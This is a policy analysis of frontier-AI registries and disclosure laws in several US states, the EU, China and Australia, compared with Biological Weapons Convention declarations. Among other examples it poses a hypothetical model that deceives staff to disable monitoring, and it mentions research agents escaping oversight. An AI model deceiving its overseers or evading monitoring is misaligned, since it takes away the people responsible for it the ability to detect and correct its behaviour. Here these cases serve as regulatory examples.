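Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its identity filing closely follows New York's. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same information on names, addresses and owners as New York's law, and companies must also designate contacts. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, the same as in New York. The main difference is that companies renew the Illinois statement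 every year, so Illinois should have more current contact details than New York.

The Illinois act does not require large developers to publish frameworks until 1 January 2028. It sets no separate start date for transparency reports, incident reports or the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which implies that these duties take effect with the act in January 2027. For the first year, Illinois will receive summaries of risk assessments from companies that it does not yet require to publish their methods. The gap may be small in practice, because the same companies must publish frameworks in California and New York.

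Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its transparency duties and may see the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Illinois is therefore the first of the three states to have an outsider routinely compare what developers publish with their internal records. However, the auditor works for the developer and reports on compliance with the act rather than on whether a model is safe.

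A company active in California, New York and Illinois will face different reporting deadlines. Suppose it learns on 1 March that a model has deceived its staff to disable monitoring, in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. It must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. In Illinois, the report must go to both the attorney general and the emergency agency.

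All three laws allow a single federal report to replace some of this work. If a state designates a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as its own, a company can declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. New York would still receive copies of the incident reports. California's law doesn't require copies, so its office could stop learning of incidents directly. Illinois will designate a federal standard only if that standard also includes independent audits.

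State officials may learn least about AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. A proposal from October 2026 would have companies disclose how they use AI to build AI. The state laws address this only through their rules on internal use. A company that thought its research agents might escape oversight would have to assess that risk and summarise the assessment. A company that used such agents for most of its research and judged them safe could comply without reporting how much of that research the agents did.

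### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is closer to a registry of models than a registry of companies. Article 52 requires a provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission when the model meets the test for "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are great enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The EU rule also has no revenue test.

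The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a training run above the threshold may therefore have to give notice before the run ends, whereas a bioweapons declaration covers the past year. The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has reported.

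The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The public would learn more from this list than from New York's, because it would name models as well as their developers. Providers must prepare technical documentation, including the computation they used for training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also report serious incidents and publish a summary of their training content.

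These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

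### China and Australia

China's system began with services offered to the public. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a provider of generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes a list of services that have completed the process. The list had 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

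The number is large because a company has to file based on the audience for its service, whatever the size of the model. The Chinese list therefore includes many products that would fall far below the American or European thresholds. It can also miss the most powerful models, since the rules do not apply to a developer that uses its model only internally. The system goes beyond self-declaration, because officials have tested how models answer politically sensitive questions before approving them. But the tests mostly concern what a model may say in public, so a model that can help with a cyberattack could still pass.

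Australia is at a much earlier stage. Chip Dispatch reported that the government announced plans in November 2026 for an AI safety regulator with binding rules for frontier developers, after a breach by an OpenAI agent. Developers have nothing new to declare in Australia until the government settles those rules.

### The lapsed federal duty in the United States

The American states built their laws around a federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order would have given the federal government much more information than New York's filing gives the state. It told companies to report their current and planned training of models above the threshold, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of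 tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to turn these instructions into a regular system. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and then answered detailed questions. Officials could have compared the reports on models with those on clusters, and if a company declared a cluster that could train a frontier model but no such model, the bureau would have had a reason to ask how the company was using it.

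The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A second order that month directed agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI. The federal framework for reviewing models that followed in 2026 is voluntary, so officials cannot treat a company's absence from it as a sign that the company has no models to review.

Of the schemes below, New York's section 1428 filing is the only one that records just developers' identities. Most of the others require, or would have required, some account of what developers are doing. The federal review framework requires nothing, and Australia has yet to set its terms.

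| Scheme | What developers provide | Kind of registry | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | Names, addresses, owners and three contacts | Identity list | Portal open; filing due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, other RAISE Act duties | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries | Activity declaration | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | The same four kinds of document | Activity declaration | In force since 1 January 2026 |
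| Illinois, SB 315 | Identity filing, the same four documents and a yearly audit | Identity list and activity declaration, partly checked from 2028 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Notice of each model with systemic risk; documentation on request | Activity declaration that the Commission can check | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| China, generative AI filing | Details of public services and a security assessment | Activity declaration with some official testing | In force since 2023 |
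| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 | Training runs, security of weights, test results and clusters | Activity declaration | Order revoked in January 2025; rule not adopted |
| US federal review framework of 2026 | Participation in reviews | No duty to declare | Voluntary |
| Australia's planned regulator | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Announced in November 2026 |

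## Choosing who declares and what the form asks

Anyone who designs a declaration has to choose a trigger, which determines who files, and a set of questions. New York's registry has a narrow trigger and requires developers only to identify themselves. The bioweapons declarations cover more kinds of activity and require far more detail about some of them. They also show how much can go undeclared when a trigger is loosely worded.

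### What the bioweapons forms ask

*Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, contains blank forms lettered A to G, although the parties dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. The cover sheet, Form 0, has a row for each form or part of a form. In each row, an official can tick "nothing to declare", or tick "nothing new to declare" and give the year of the last declaration.

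The sheet has no box for new information, so an official who has some should leave the row empty, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015). An empty row can therefore mean either that the form contains new information or that the official overlooked the row. Under the guide, officials should write "nothing to declare" on the form itself as well. But governments answer the cover sheet in different ways, the head of the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) told delegates in Geneva in August 2025, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Britain said it could support a simpler sheet.

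On Form A, a government first declares its maximum-containment laboratories, usually called biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), which handle germs that spread easily, cause serious disease and usually have no effective treatment or vaccine. For each laboratory, it gives the name, address, responsible organisation and funding sources, including the defence ministry if it contributes. It also gives the number and size of the containment units and a general description of the work, including the types of germ.

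A country without a BSL-4 laboratory only has to say whether it has laboratories at BSL-3 or BSL-2. A country with one BSL-3 laboratory gives the same answer as a country with two hundred. A country with a BSL-4 laboratory skips the question, so this part of its declaration contains no information about its BSL-3 laboratories.

At the Geneva meeting, Belarus asked for more information about BioCity, a new biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or higher. It hoped Lithuania would supply the information through the CBMs. But Lithuania could fill in every form correctly without naming the park, unless the park has a BSL-4 laboratory, makes human vaccines or does biodefence work.

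The second part of Form A covers biodefence programmes, whatever the safety level of their laboratories. A government first states whether it has one. If it does, it describes the programme's aims, funding, contractors and structure, and completes a sheet for each facility that devotes a "substantial proportion" of its resources to the programme. These sheets are the most revealing part of the CBMs. They give floor areas at each safety level, numbers of military and civilian staff, the scientists' disciplines, spending on research, development and testing, the past year's publications, and any outdoor experiments with airborne germs.

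The form does not define "substantial proportion". If 20 people in a research institute of 500 work on biodefence, a government could argue that 4% of the staff is not substantial and leave the institute out of its declaration. It would have to declare an independent laboratory with the same 20 people.

The rules for declaring work abroad are also partly unclear. The form covers facilities under a government's "jurisdiction or control anywhere", so a government should declare a biodefence laboratory it runs overseas. It is less clear who should declare a laboratory that one government funds and another runs. Russia complained in Geneva that states doing military medical and biological work in other countries provide no information about it through the CBMs, and proposed an extra form for it.

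Form B covers disease outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern, though its instructions note that there is no universal standard for what counts as a departure. They treat some cases as especially important, such as a disease new to the region or an outbreak near a declared laboratory. The government reports the place, the suspected source, the symptoms, and the numbers of cases and deaths. It may instead link to a website with outbreak data. This saves the government some work, but the reader then has to find the unusual outbreak among the ordinary ones.

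Forms C and E concern policy. Form C has no set fields and invites governments to describe their rules on publishing biological research and to name relevant journals. Form E is a grid of yes-or-no answers on whether a country has laws, regulations or other measures on banned weapons, on exports and imports of germs and toxins, and on laboratory safety and security. A reader learns whether a law exists, but not what it prohibits or whether anyone enforces it, though other governments can ask for the text of the law.

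A country uses Form F to declare whether it has had an offensive or defensive biological programme since 1 January 1946, when the programme ran and what it did. It uses Form G to list plants that make human vaccines its government has licensed.

### One country's entries

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs illustrates its guide with entries adapted from a British declaration. Form F requires an account of the past only from 1946, but Britain's goes back to 1940, when its weapons programme began. It describes trials of anthrax bombs on Gruinard Island in 1942 and 1943, and a stockpile of five million cattle cakes containing anthrax spores, which Britain never used. Britain destroyed the cakes after the war, except for a few boxes kept as curiosities until 1972, and had abandoned offensive work by 1957. It could have left out the trials and the making of the cakes, since both took place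 before 1946.

The guide also prints three British entries for Form G, two of them for plants in Speke, Liverpool. The MedImmune entry describes its products only as "Influenza vaccine". The Novartis entry reports that the plant made two kinds of influenza vaccine in 2007, grew the viruses in eggs, used genetically modified strains of bird flu, took extra precautions to protect its workers, and planned to move to a new building. Both entries are complete, because the form requires only a name, a mailing address and a general description of the diseases covered.

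Form G has no question about how much a plant can produce, although quantity is one of the main clues to whether biological work is peaceful. It also omits plants that make vaccines only for animals, though the guide treats declaring them as optional. The wording could also exclude factories that make human vaccines solely for export under foreign licences, and factories that grow bacteria to make enzymes. Russia has proposed adding animal vaccine plants, and Britain said in Geneva that it could favour expanding Form G along with Forms A and E.

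### The draft Protocol counted people

The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999), which negotiated the Protocol, tried to write tighter triggers. It drafted a duty to declare all listed activities and facilities, whoever owned or controlled them. In March 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a 210-page compromise text. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes how the triggers in that text would have worked.

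For biodefence, Tóth replaced the vague proportion with staffing thresholds. A government would have declared every facility that worked on toxins, airborne germs or the ways germs cause disease, if the work took 15 person-years or the facility employed more than 15 people. A government with fewer than ten such facilities could instead have declared the largest ones that together made up 80% of the effort. If a country's facilities didn't meet these tests, the threshold would have dropped to more than two people or two person-years of experimental work.

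Under this rule, the 20-person group inside the large institute would probably have counted. But the rule was unfair in its own way, which worried some delegations. A country with a large programme might not have to declare a laboratory with 14 people, while a country with only small laboratories would have to declare one with three. A precise threshold would also be easier to evade, since a government could split a laboratory of 16 people into two of eight.

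Governments also disagreed about which activities to count. The United States, which had a large biodefence programme, wanted to declare only research and development. Tóth's text added testing and evaluation, and France suggested that it might also cover production.

The starting date for past programmes was just as political. China wanted to go back to 1925, which would have covered Japan's wartime programme, while France preferred 1975. Tóth settled on 1946 for offensive programmes. Each country would give a general account from then until the BWC came into force for it, with more detail on weapons facilities for the last ten years of that period. For defensive programmes, he asked for the ten years before the Protocol came into force. France preferred five because it thought ten would create a lot of work.

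### Counting computation

When AI laws use a precise number, it is usually an amount of computation. Engineers commonly estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction.

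Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters in total, an official who used that number would get 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the correct figure.

The training run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the way through, and finishes below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer then spends another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on later training, the total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. The state laws count this training, so the model would become a frontier model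 in New York, which it would not under a law that counted only the first stage.

Because the margin is only 2%, the answer depends on small accounting decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several that a law would have to settle. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether that computation should count. If the developer in the example spent 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that way and the law excluded it, the total would fall to 9.7 × 10²⁵, below the states' threshold. The law would also have to settle whether to count computation lost when training runs crash and restart, or spent on experimental methods that produce no improvement. A model that keeps learning while customers use it would be even harder to measure, because its training has no clear end.

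These questions have become more important as later training has grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that later training used only about 1% of the computation when lawmakers first proposed such thresholds, and that industry observers had since put the share at 10% to 20%. They warned that states with similar laws might count computation differently, so a model could be declarable in one state but not in another.

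*AI Model Registries*, the 2024 proposal for national registries, would accept a compute figure within 10% of an independent assessment. For the model in the example, an acceptable figure could be as low as 9.2 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place it below the American threshold. Requiring a filing from any developer whose own estimate is within 10% of the threshold would remove most of the temptation to round down.

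The proposal also has triggers for data and size, so a developer would register a model that reached 10²⁶ FLOP, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. By the same approximation, the token trigger adds only models with fewer than about 167 billion active parameters, because larger models trained on 10¹⁴ tokens already pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The parameter trigger adds only models trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens.

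### Companies, models and capabilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws should apply to companies instead of models. They base much of their case on OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024. Its gains came largely from reinforcement learning and from spending more computation on each answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

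Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on, for example, a company's total annual spending on AI research or on computation. A large developer would then be covered whichever training method it used, and officials could ask about matters not specific to one model, such as how the company protects its research secrets. They also estimate that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

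Spending is a better measure than the revenue test in the state laws, because revenue usually comes after research. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model past 10²⁶ FLOP and sell nothing. Under New York's law, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to register. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a series of very capable models trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would not have to register either.

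A spending trigger also has weaknesses. Lawyers would argue about which salaries and chips count as AI research, much as engineers argue about which operations count as training. The trigger would also miss a small group that cheaply adapts a powerful model someone else released. The case for a company trigger is strongest when a government is deciding who should file. Companies that file still have to report on their models, because a list of large AI companies would give officials little information that isn't already public.

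A capability trigger comes closest to what worries governments. *AI Model Registries* would lower the compute threshold to 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the usual figure, for models shown to make dangerous work easier in fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for models trained mainly on data from those fields. The data rule is easier to apply because the developer knows what data it chose. Under the capability rule, nobody knows whether a model must be declared until someone tests it, so a developer that avoids testing may avoid registering.

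Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly object that governments want declarations partly to learn which abilities are dangerous. For now, a capability test makes more sense as an addition to a compute or spending threshold than as a replacement.

### What the triggers miss

The most serious gap is that developers would not have to register models they keep for themselves, however capable those models are. *AI Model Registries* would require registration only before public deployment.

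The proposal acknowledged that a model could do harm before its release, for example if its developer lost control of it during a test or someone stole its weights. It still set the later date because developers would have more accurate information by then, would not have to register experiments they never released, and would need less supervision. It also drew from other industries the principle that a product should be on the register before it can harm the public. Drug companies in the United States register new drugs before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register before manufacturing begins. By that principle, a model that can break into computer systems should be on the register before its developer gives it access to the internet, even if only employees use it.

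New York and California partly close this gap with the summaries of internal risk that they require from large developers.

Compute thresholds leave another gap, which widens every year as training becomes more efficient. *AI Model Registries* cited estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 could be reproduced two years later with between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵, far below the American threshold. After three years it would take between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold as well. The largest developers will continue to pass the thresholds because they keep building bigger models, but the thresholds will miss developers who match last year's abilities with less computation.

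National registries also have trouble covering developers abroad. New York can require a filing from a foreign company that offers its model in the state, but it has little power over one that trains a model overseas and posts the weights online. The 2024 proposal would require business users to check that a model is registered, which would push foreign developers that want American customers to register, but it would not affect a model that a foreign developer uses only at home. BWC parties are asked to declare what they control anywhere in the world, so a facility missing from one country's declaration may appear in another's. AI registries will overlap in this way only if several countries adopt similar triggers and share their lists.

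### What the 2024 proposal would ask

The proposed entry for each model is much longer than New York's filing. The table sorts the entry's main fields by whether an outsider could confirm them from records the developer doesn't control.

| What the developer would declare | Could an outsider confirm it? | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, registration number, address | Yes | Company register |
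| Release date, licence, public access to weights, data or code | Yes | The published model and its licence |
| Main purposes and user documentation | Mostly | The product itself |
| Cloud provider, total capacity of the computing clusters | Partly | The provider's records, if the developer rents |
| Training compute | Partly | Bills and chip purchases, which limit the total but don't divide it between models |
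| Results of the developer's own tests | Partly | Repeat tests, if outsiders can use the model |
| Number of parameters, type of architecture | Only if the weights are public | The weights |
| Amount and types of training data | No | None |
| Security measures | No | None |
| Monitoring after release | No | None |

The fields that outsiders can confirm mostly identify the company and its product. To judge whether a model is dangerous or could be stolen, officials have to rely on the fields near the bottom. Outsiders can confirm even less about an unreleased model, because they have no product to test and no published licence to read.

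Some of the proposed precision is also unrealistic. Developers would have to state the number of training tokens to within 5%, a stricter standard than the 10% allowed for computation, although almost nobody outside the company could check the figure. The number is still useful because computation is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so a developer that wanted to understate one of these figures would have to adjust another to match. If it declared 400 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens and only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an official could calculate that the first two figures imply about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and ask the developer to explain the difference.

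Under the proposal, developers would report results only from safety tests they had already chosen to run, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This keeps the burden low, but a careless developer would have less to declare than a careful one. A fixed list of dangerous abilities, with "not tested" as a permitted answer, would show which abilities each developer had left untested.

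*AI Model Registries* deliberately left out some useful fields. Its proposed registry would not initially ask where training data came from or whether it was copyrighted, because developers would resist. The paper also rejected detailed questions about hardware, partly because a leaked list of data centre locations could help saboteurs. It cited the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. BWC parties do give the addresses of their most dangerous laboratories, and most now share their declarations only with other parties.

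### How long the form should be

Adding questions to fill every gap could make the declarations worse. CBW Events observed that extra requirements in the CBMs may reduce the number of returns, though simpler forms may yield less valuable information. At a workshop in late 2024, the ISU surveyed about 60 of the officials who prepare the current forms. A third said they spent more than two weeks on the task, and another fifth said they spent two weeks. Only 18% felt confident that they knew what to do.

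The parties have responded by accepting partial declarations. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a government can begin with the forms it has information for and add the rest in later years. Bhutan told the Geneva meeting that small states lack technical capacity more than political will, and asked the ISU to consult governments that struggle with the forms before anyone changes them. A short, accurate declaration from a small country with few laboratories is more useful than a longer one it never finishes.

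AI developers have a different problem. A company that can afford a frontier training run has lawyers and engineers, and it already knows how many chips it used and how long they ran. Its reluctance will come mainly from secrecy and fear of liability, so a longer form is more likely to bring vague answers than missing ones. *AI Model Registries* warned that officials would find a technical description of a model's architecture hard to verify, which could encourage developers to keep it general. Questions answered with a number or a yes or no leave less room for vagueness than requests for a description.

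To save work, the proposal would also let developers group similar models into a family. They would update entries twice a year but file a complete new one only when a model exceeded the most capable earlier version by 20% in computation, size or training data, or when it crossed a threshold in a test of dangerous abilities. The rule should require developers to compare each version with the last complete entry. If they could compare it with the version just before it, four increases of 19% would double the computation without a complete new entry.

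An AI registry could limit the burden without leaving out smaller developers by following the biodefence part of Form A. Every government answers an easy yes-or-no question, and only those that answer yes fill in the long sheets. Similarly, every company that spends more than a set amount on AI research could report the computation used to train its largest model, released or not. Companies that report more than a second threshold would complete a full entry for each model above it. The registry should not accept a blank on the short form, so that even a company just below the second threshold has put on record a number that later evidence could contradict.

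## Getting declarations filed

Until 2021, fewer than half of the BWC parties sent in a declaration in any year. Participation has grown quickly since then, although governments still face no penalty for not filing. The growth gives some idea of how much a registry can achieve through reminders and practical help before it needs legal force.

### Who files and who doesn't

Only 17 governments filed in 1987, the first year. The yearly total then rose unevenly, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU), with a long slump between 1996 and 2003, a period that included most of the Protocol talks and their collapse.

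| Year of filing | Returns |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1991 | 43 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2003 | 35 |
| 2007 | 66 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2017 | 78 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 |

From 2017 to 2021, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU) received between 78 and 92 returns a year. The 92 returns in 2021 came from just over half of the 183 parties at the time. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events, and the 2024 total is about 60% of the parties. The 2025 count comes from the ISU's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), which predicted that the final total would set another record.

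Nine countries filed every year from 1987 to 2021: Britain, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain and the United States. China missed only the first two years. Russia's perfect record began while the Soviet Union was still running Biopreparat, so regular filing does not prove honesty.

The number of parties that file every year has barely changed. From 2017 to 2021, it was 65. According to the United Nations transcript, the head of the ISU told delegates in August 2025 that 63 had filed every year from 2020 to 2025, though some of the 2025 returns had yet to arrive. Much of the recent growth must therefore have come from governments that started recently or skip years. The declarations make it possible to follow a country's laboratories from year to year for about a third of the parties.

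The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. At the end of 2021, this group consisted largely of small island states, such as Nauru and Tonga, and African countries, such as Ghana and Rwanda, but it also included Venezuela and Viet Nam. Some of the group have since started filing regularly, including Mauritania and the State of Palestine, which by September 2025 had each filed in at least three of the previous five years. Other governments filed and then stopped, such as North Korea, which filed once in the first 35 years.

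These totals count governments, not laboratories. A missing return from Tonga leaves out far fewer laboratories than one from a country with a large biotechnology industry, and most countries with large industries do file. The returns therefore probably cover more than 60% of the world's declarable laboratories, but nobody has an independent list to check this against.

### Why governments don't file

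A government that files nothing faces no penalty, and the parties disagree about whether it has done anything wrong. The CBMs are politically binding, which some governments interpret as an obligation to file and others as encouragement. The interview study *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* concluded that this disagreement probably contributes to low participation. Delegates debated the same question in August 2025, and several wanted to settle it by making the returns mandatory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). When Germany asked at that meeting which year a new party's first return should cover, the head of the ISU had no precise answer.

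Lack of capacity is the reason officials give most readily. The person who compiles the return often needs facts from several other ministries, and in many countries has no legal authority to demand them. Officials also told the ISU that they lacked staff, had more urgent work, or could not finish by 15 April. In the ISU's survey of officials at its 2024 workshop, 42% had worked on the declarations for only one or two years, and about half said they needed at least some guidance.

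The benefit of filing is also hard to see. CBW Events suggested that uncertainty about what the system achieves may reduce the number of returns. The same survey gives some support to that view. About 29% of officials said they never read other countries' declarations, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% did so regularly, even though officials are the people most likely to take an interest. An official who spends two weeks on a return may reasonably doubt that anyone abroad will read it.

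Governments that do not file declarations have said very little about why. In 2012 and 2013 the parties agreed that it would help to know the reasons, and asked the chairman to request them in a yearly reminder letter. The ISU reported in 2022 that it had received little information, and its head said much the same in 2025. Most of the known explanations therefore come from officials who attended workshops or asked for help, and may overstate staff shortages and understate indifference. A government with something to hide could also claim to be short of staff, and nobody could contradict it.

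### What raised the numbers

Until 2006, United Nations officials bound the returns into a single document, typically more than 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages, and sent printed copies to the parties' diplomatic missions. They had no explicit authority to remind a government that it had missed the deadline.

The review conference of 2006 created the ISU, asked each government to name a contact person for the declarations, arranged for a reminder three months before the deadline, and moved the forms online. Returns rose from 58 in 2006 to 66 in 2007. The reforms may not explain this rise, because returns had already climbed from 35 to 58 in the three years before them, and in the eight years after 2007 they grew only to 73. By January 2022, 129 governments had named a contact person, but only 92 had filed the year before, so at least 37 governments with a contact person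 had sent nothing.

Training seems to have helped more. Since 2022 the ISU has held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties, and officials from 22 countries have explained how they prepare their returns. The yearly number of returns rose by 21 between 2021 and 2024, three times the increase over the eight years from 2007 to 2015. The head of the ISU says the first return is the hardest, and nine governments sent their first in 2025, compared with one in 2020. Sixty-seven governments met the deadline in 2025, up from 39 in 2020.

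The ISU credits the rise to both its outreach and growing interest among governments, which the Covid-19 pandemic may have encouraged, so the evidence does not prove that training caused it. But training, unlike a reminder, addresses the problem that officials describe.

Electronic filing has probably mattered less. The ISU introduced an online platform in 2018 and rebuilt it in 2024, but governments used it for only 30 of the first 102 returns in 2025. Most still email a document. The platform may be more useful to readers, who can search and translate the returns.

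Accepting partial returns has made it easier for states to start filing. In 2012 and 2013 the parties agreed that a "less than perfect" first return would have no negative consequences, though delegates in 2025 wanted partial returns to remain a temporary stage. Partial returns also make the totals harder to interpret, because a return with one completed form counts the same as Britain's more extensive one. The ISU does not analyse the contents, so its statistics don't show whether more returns mean more information.

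The gains also depend on donations. The ISU has a staff of four, and voluntary contributions from governments and the EU pay for most of the outreach. Its head warned in 2025 that progress could be reversed if the contributions stopped. A draft before the parties that year proposed a regular training programme run by the ISU. Iran wanted it held online and funded voluntarily. CBW Events reported that delegates provisionally agreed on the whole CBM section of the draft in August 2026. Nobody is bound by that section unless delegates also agree on the rest of the draft at a final session that opens on 7 December.

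### What AI companies disclose voluntarily

AI companies have a shorter record of voluntary disclosure, and a shortage of staff cannot explain the gaps in it.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Nine more had joined by summer 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

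A zero in that study means that a company published nothing that earned a point. The company may still guard its weights well and have good reason to keep its security methods from thieves. A public pledge is a poor way to obtain this information, but a confidential registry could collect it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a scheme more like the CBMs. It grew out of the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a standard questionnaire on how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. About twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the answers are descriptions of policies, so a company can complete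 the questionnaire without giving the size of any model.

It is also impossible to say whether twenty is a good turnout, because the OECD's scheme has no list of developers that ought to take part. The ISU can calculate a participation rate for the BWC because it has a list of the parties.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering topics such as training data, use of computation and the effects of models after release. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

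Changes in method account for some of this movement. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. For the second, they asked developers to submit reports, and several disclosed previously unpublished facts, much as some governments file once the ISU contacts them directly. The third edition used new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so a lower average does not prove that every company became more secretive. Within that edition, though, IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were least open about data, computation and the use and impact of their models. Without a legal duty, each company decides how much to reveal, and the subjects it is most likely to leave out include some that a regulator needs to know about to apply a threshold.

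### What New York's fine amounts to

New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register comes to $365,000 over a full year. That is 0.073% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than ten minutes.

The penalties for breaking the RAISE Act's other duties are larger. All the American sums are fixed, so they shrink relative to a company as it grows, while the EU's maximum rises with turnover.

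| Penalty | Maximum | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, a year without registering | $365,000 | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| New York, first violation of other duties | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| California's SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

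The small fine for not registering is probably enough to get a well-known developer to register. The form takes little work, the state already knows the company exists, and its absence from the published list would be embarrassing. Operating without a current filing is also illegal, although the section in the New York State Senate's text provides only for monetary penalties. The required notice and hearing give a company that forgot to file a chance to correct the lapse.

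The calculation is different for an obscure developer, because large frontier developers also have to share the cost of administering the law, and a company that stays unknown to the office pays nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's share is $2 million a year. If the office discovers the company after a year, the company owes the $2 million plus the $365,000 fine. On money alone, hiding is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 85%, since 85% of $2.365 million is about $2 million.

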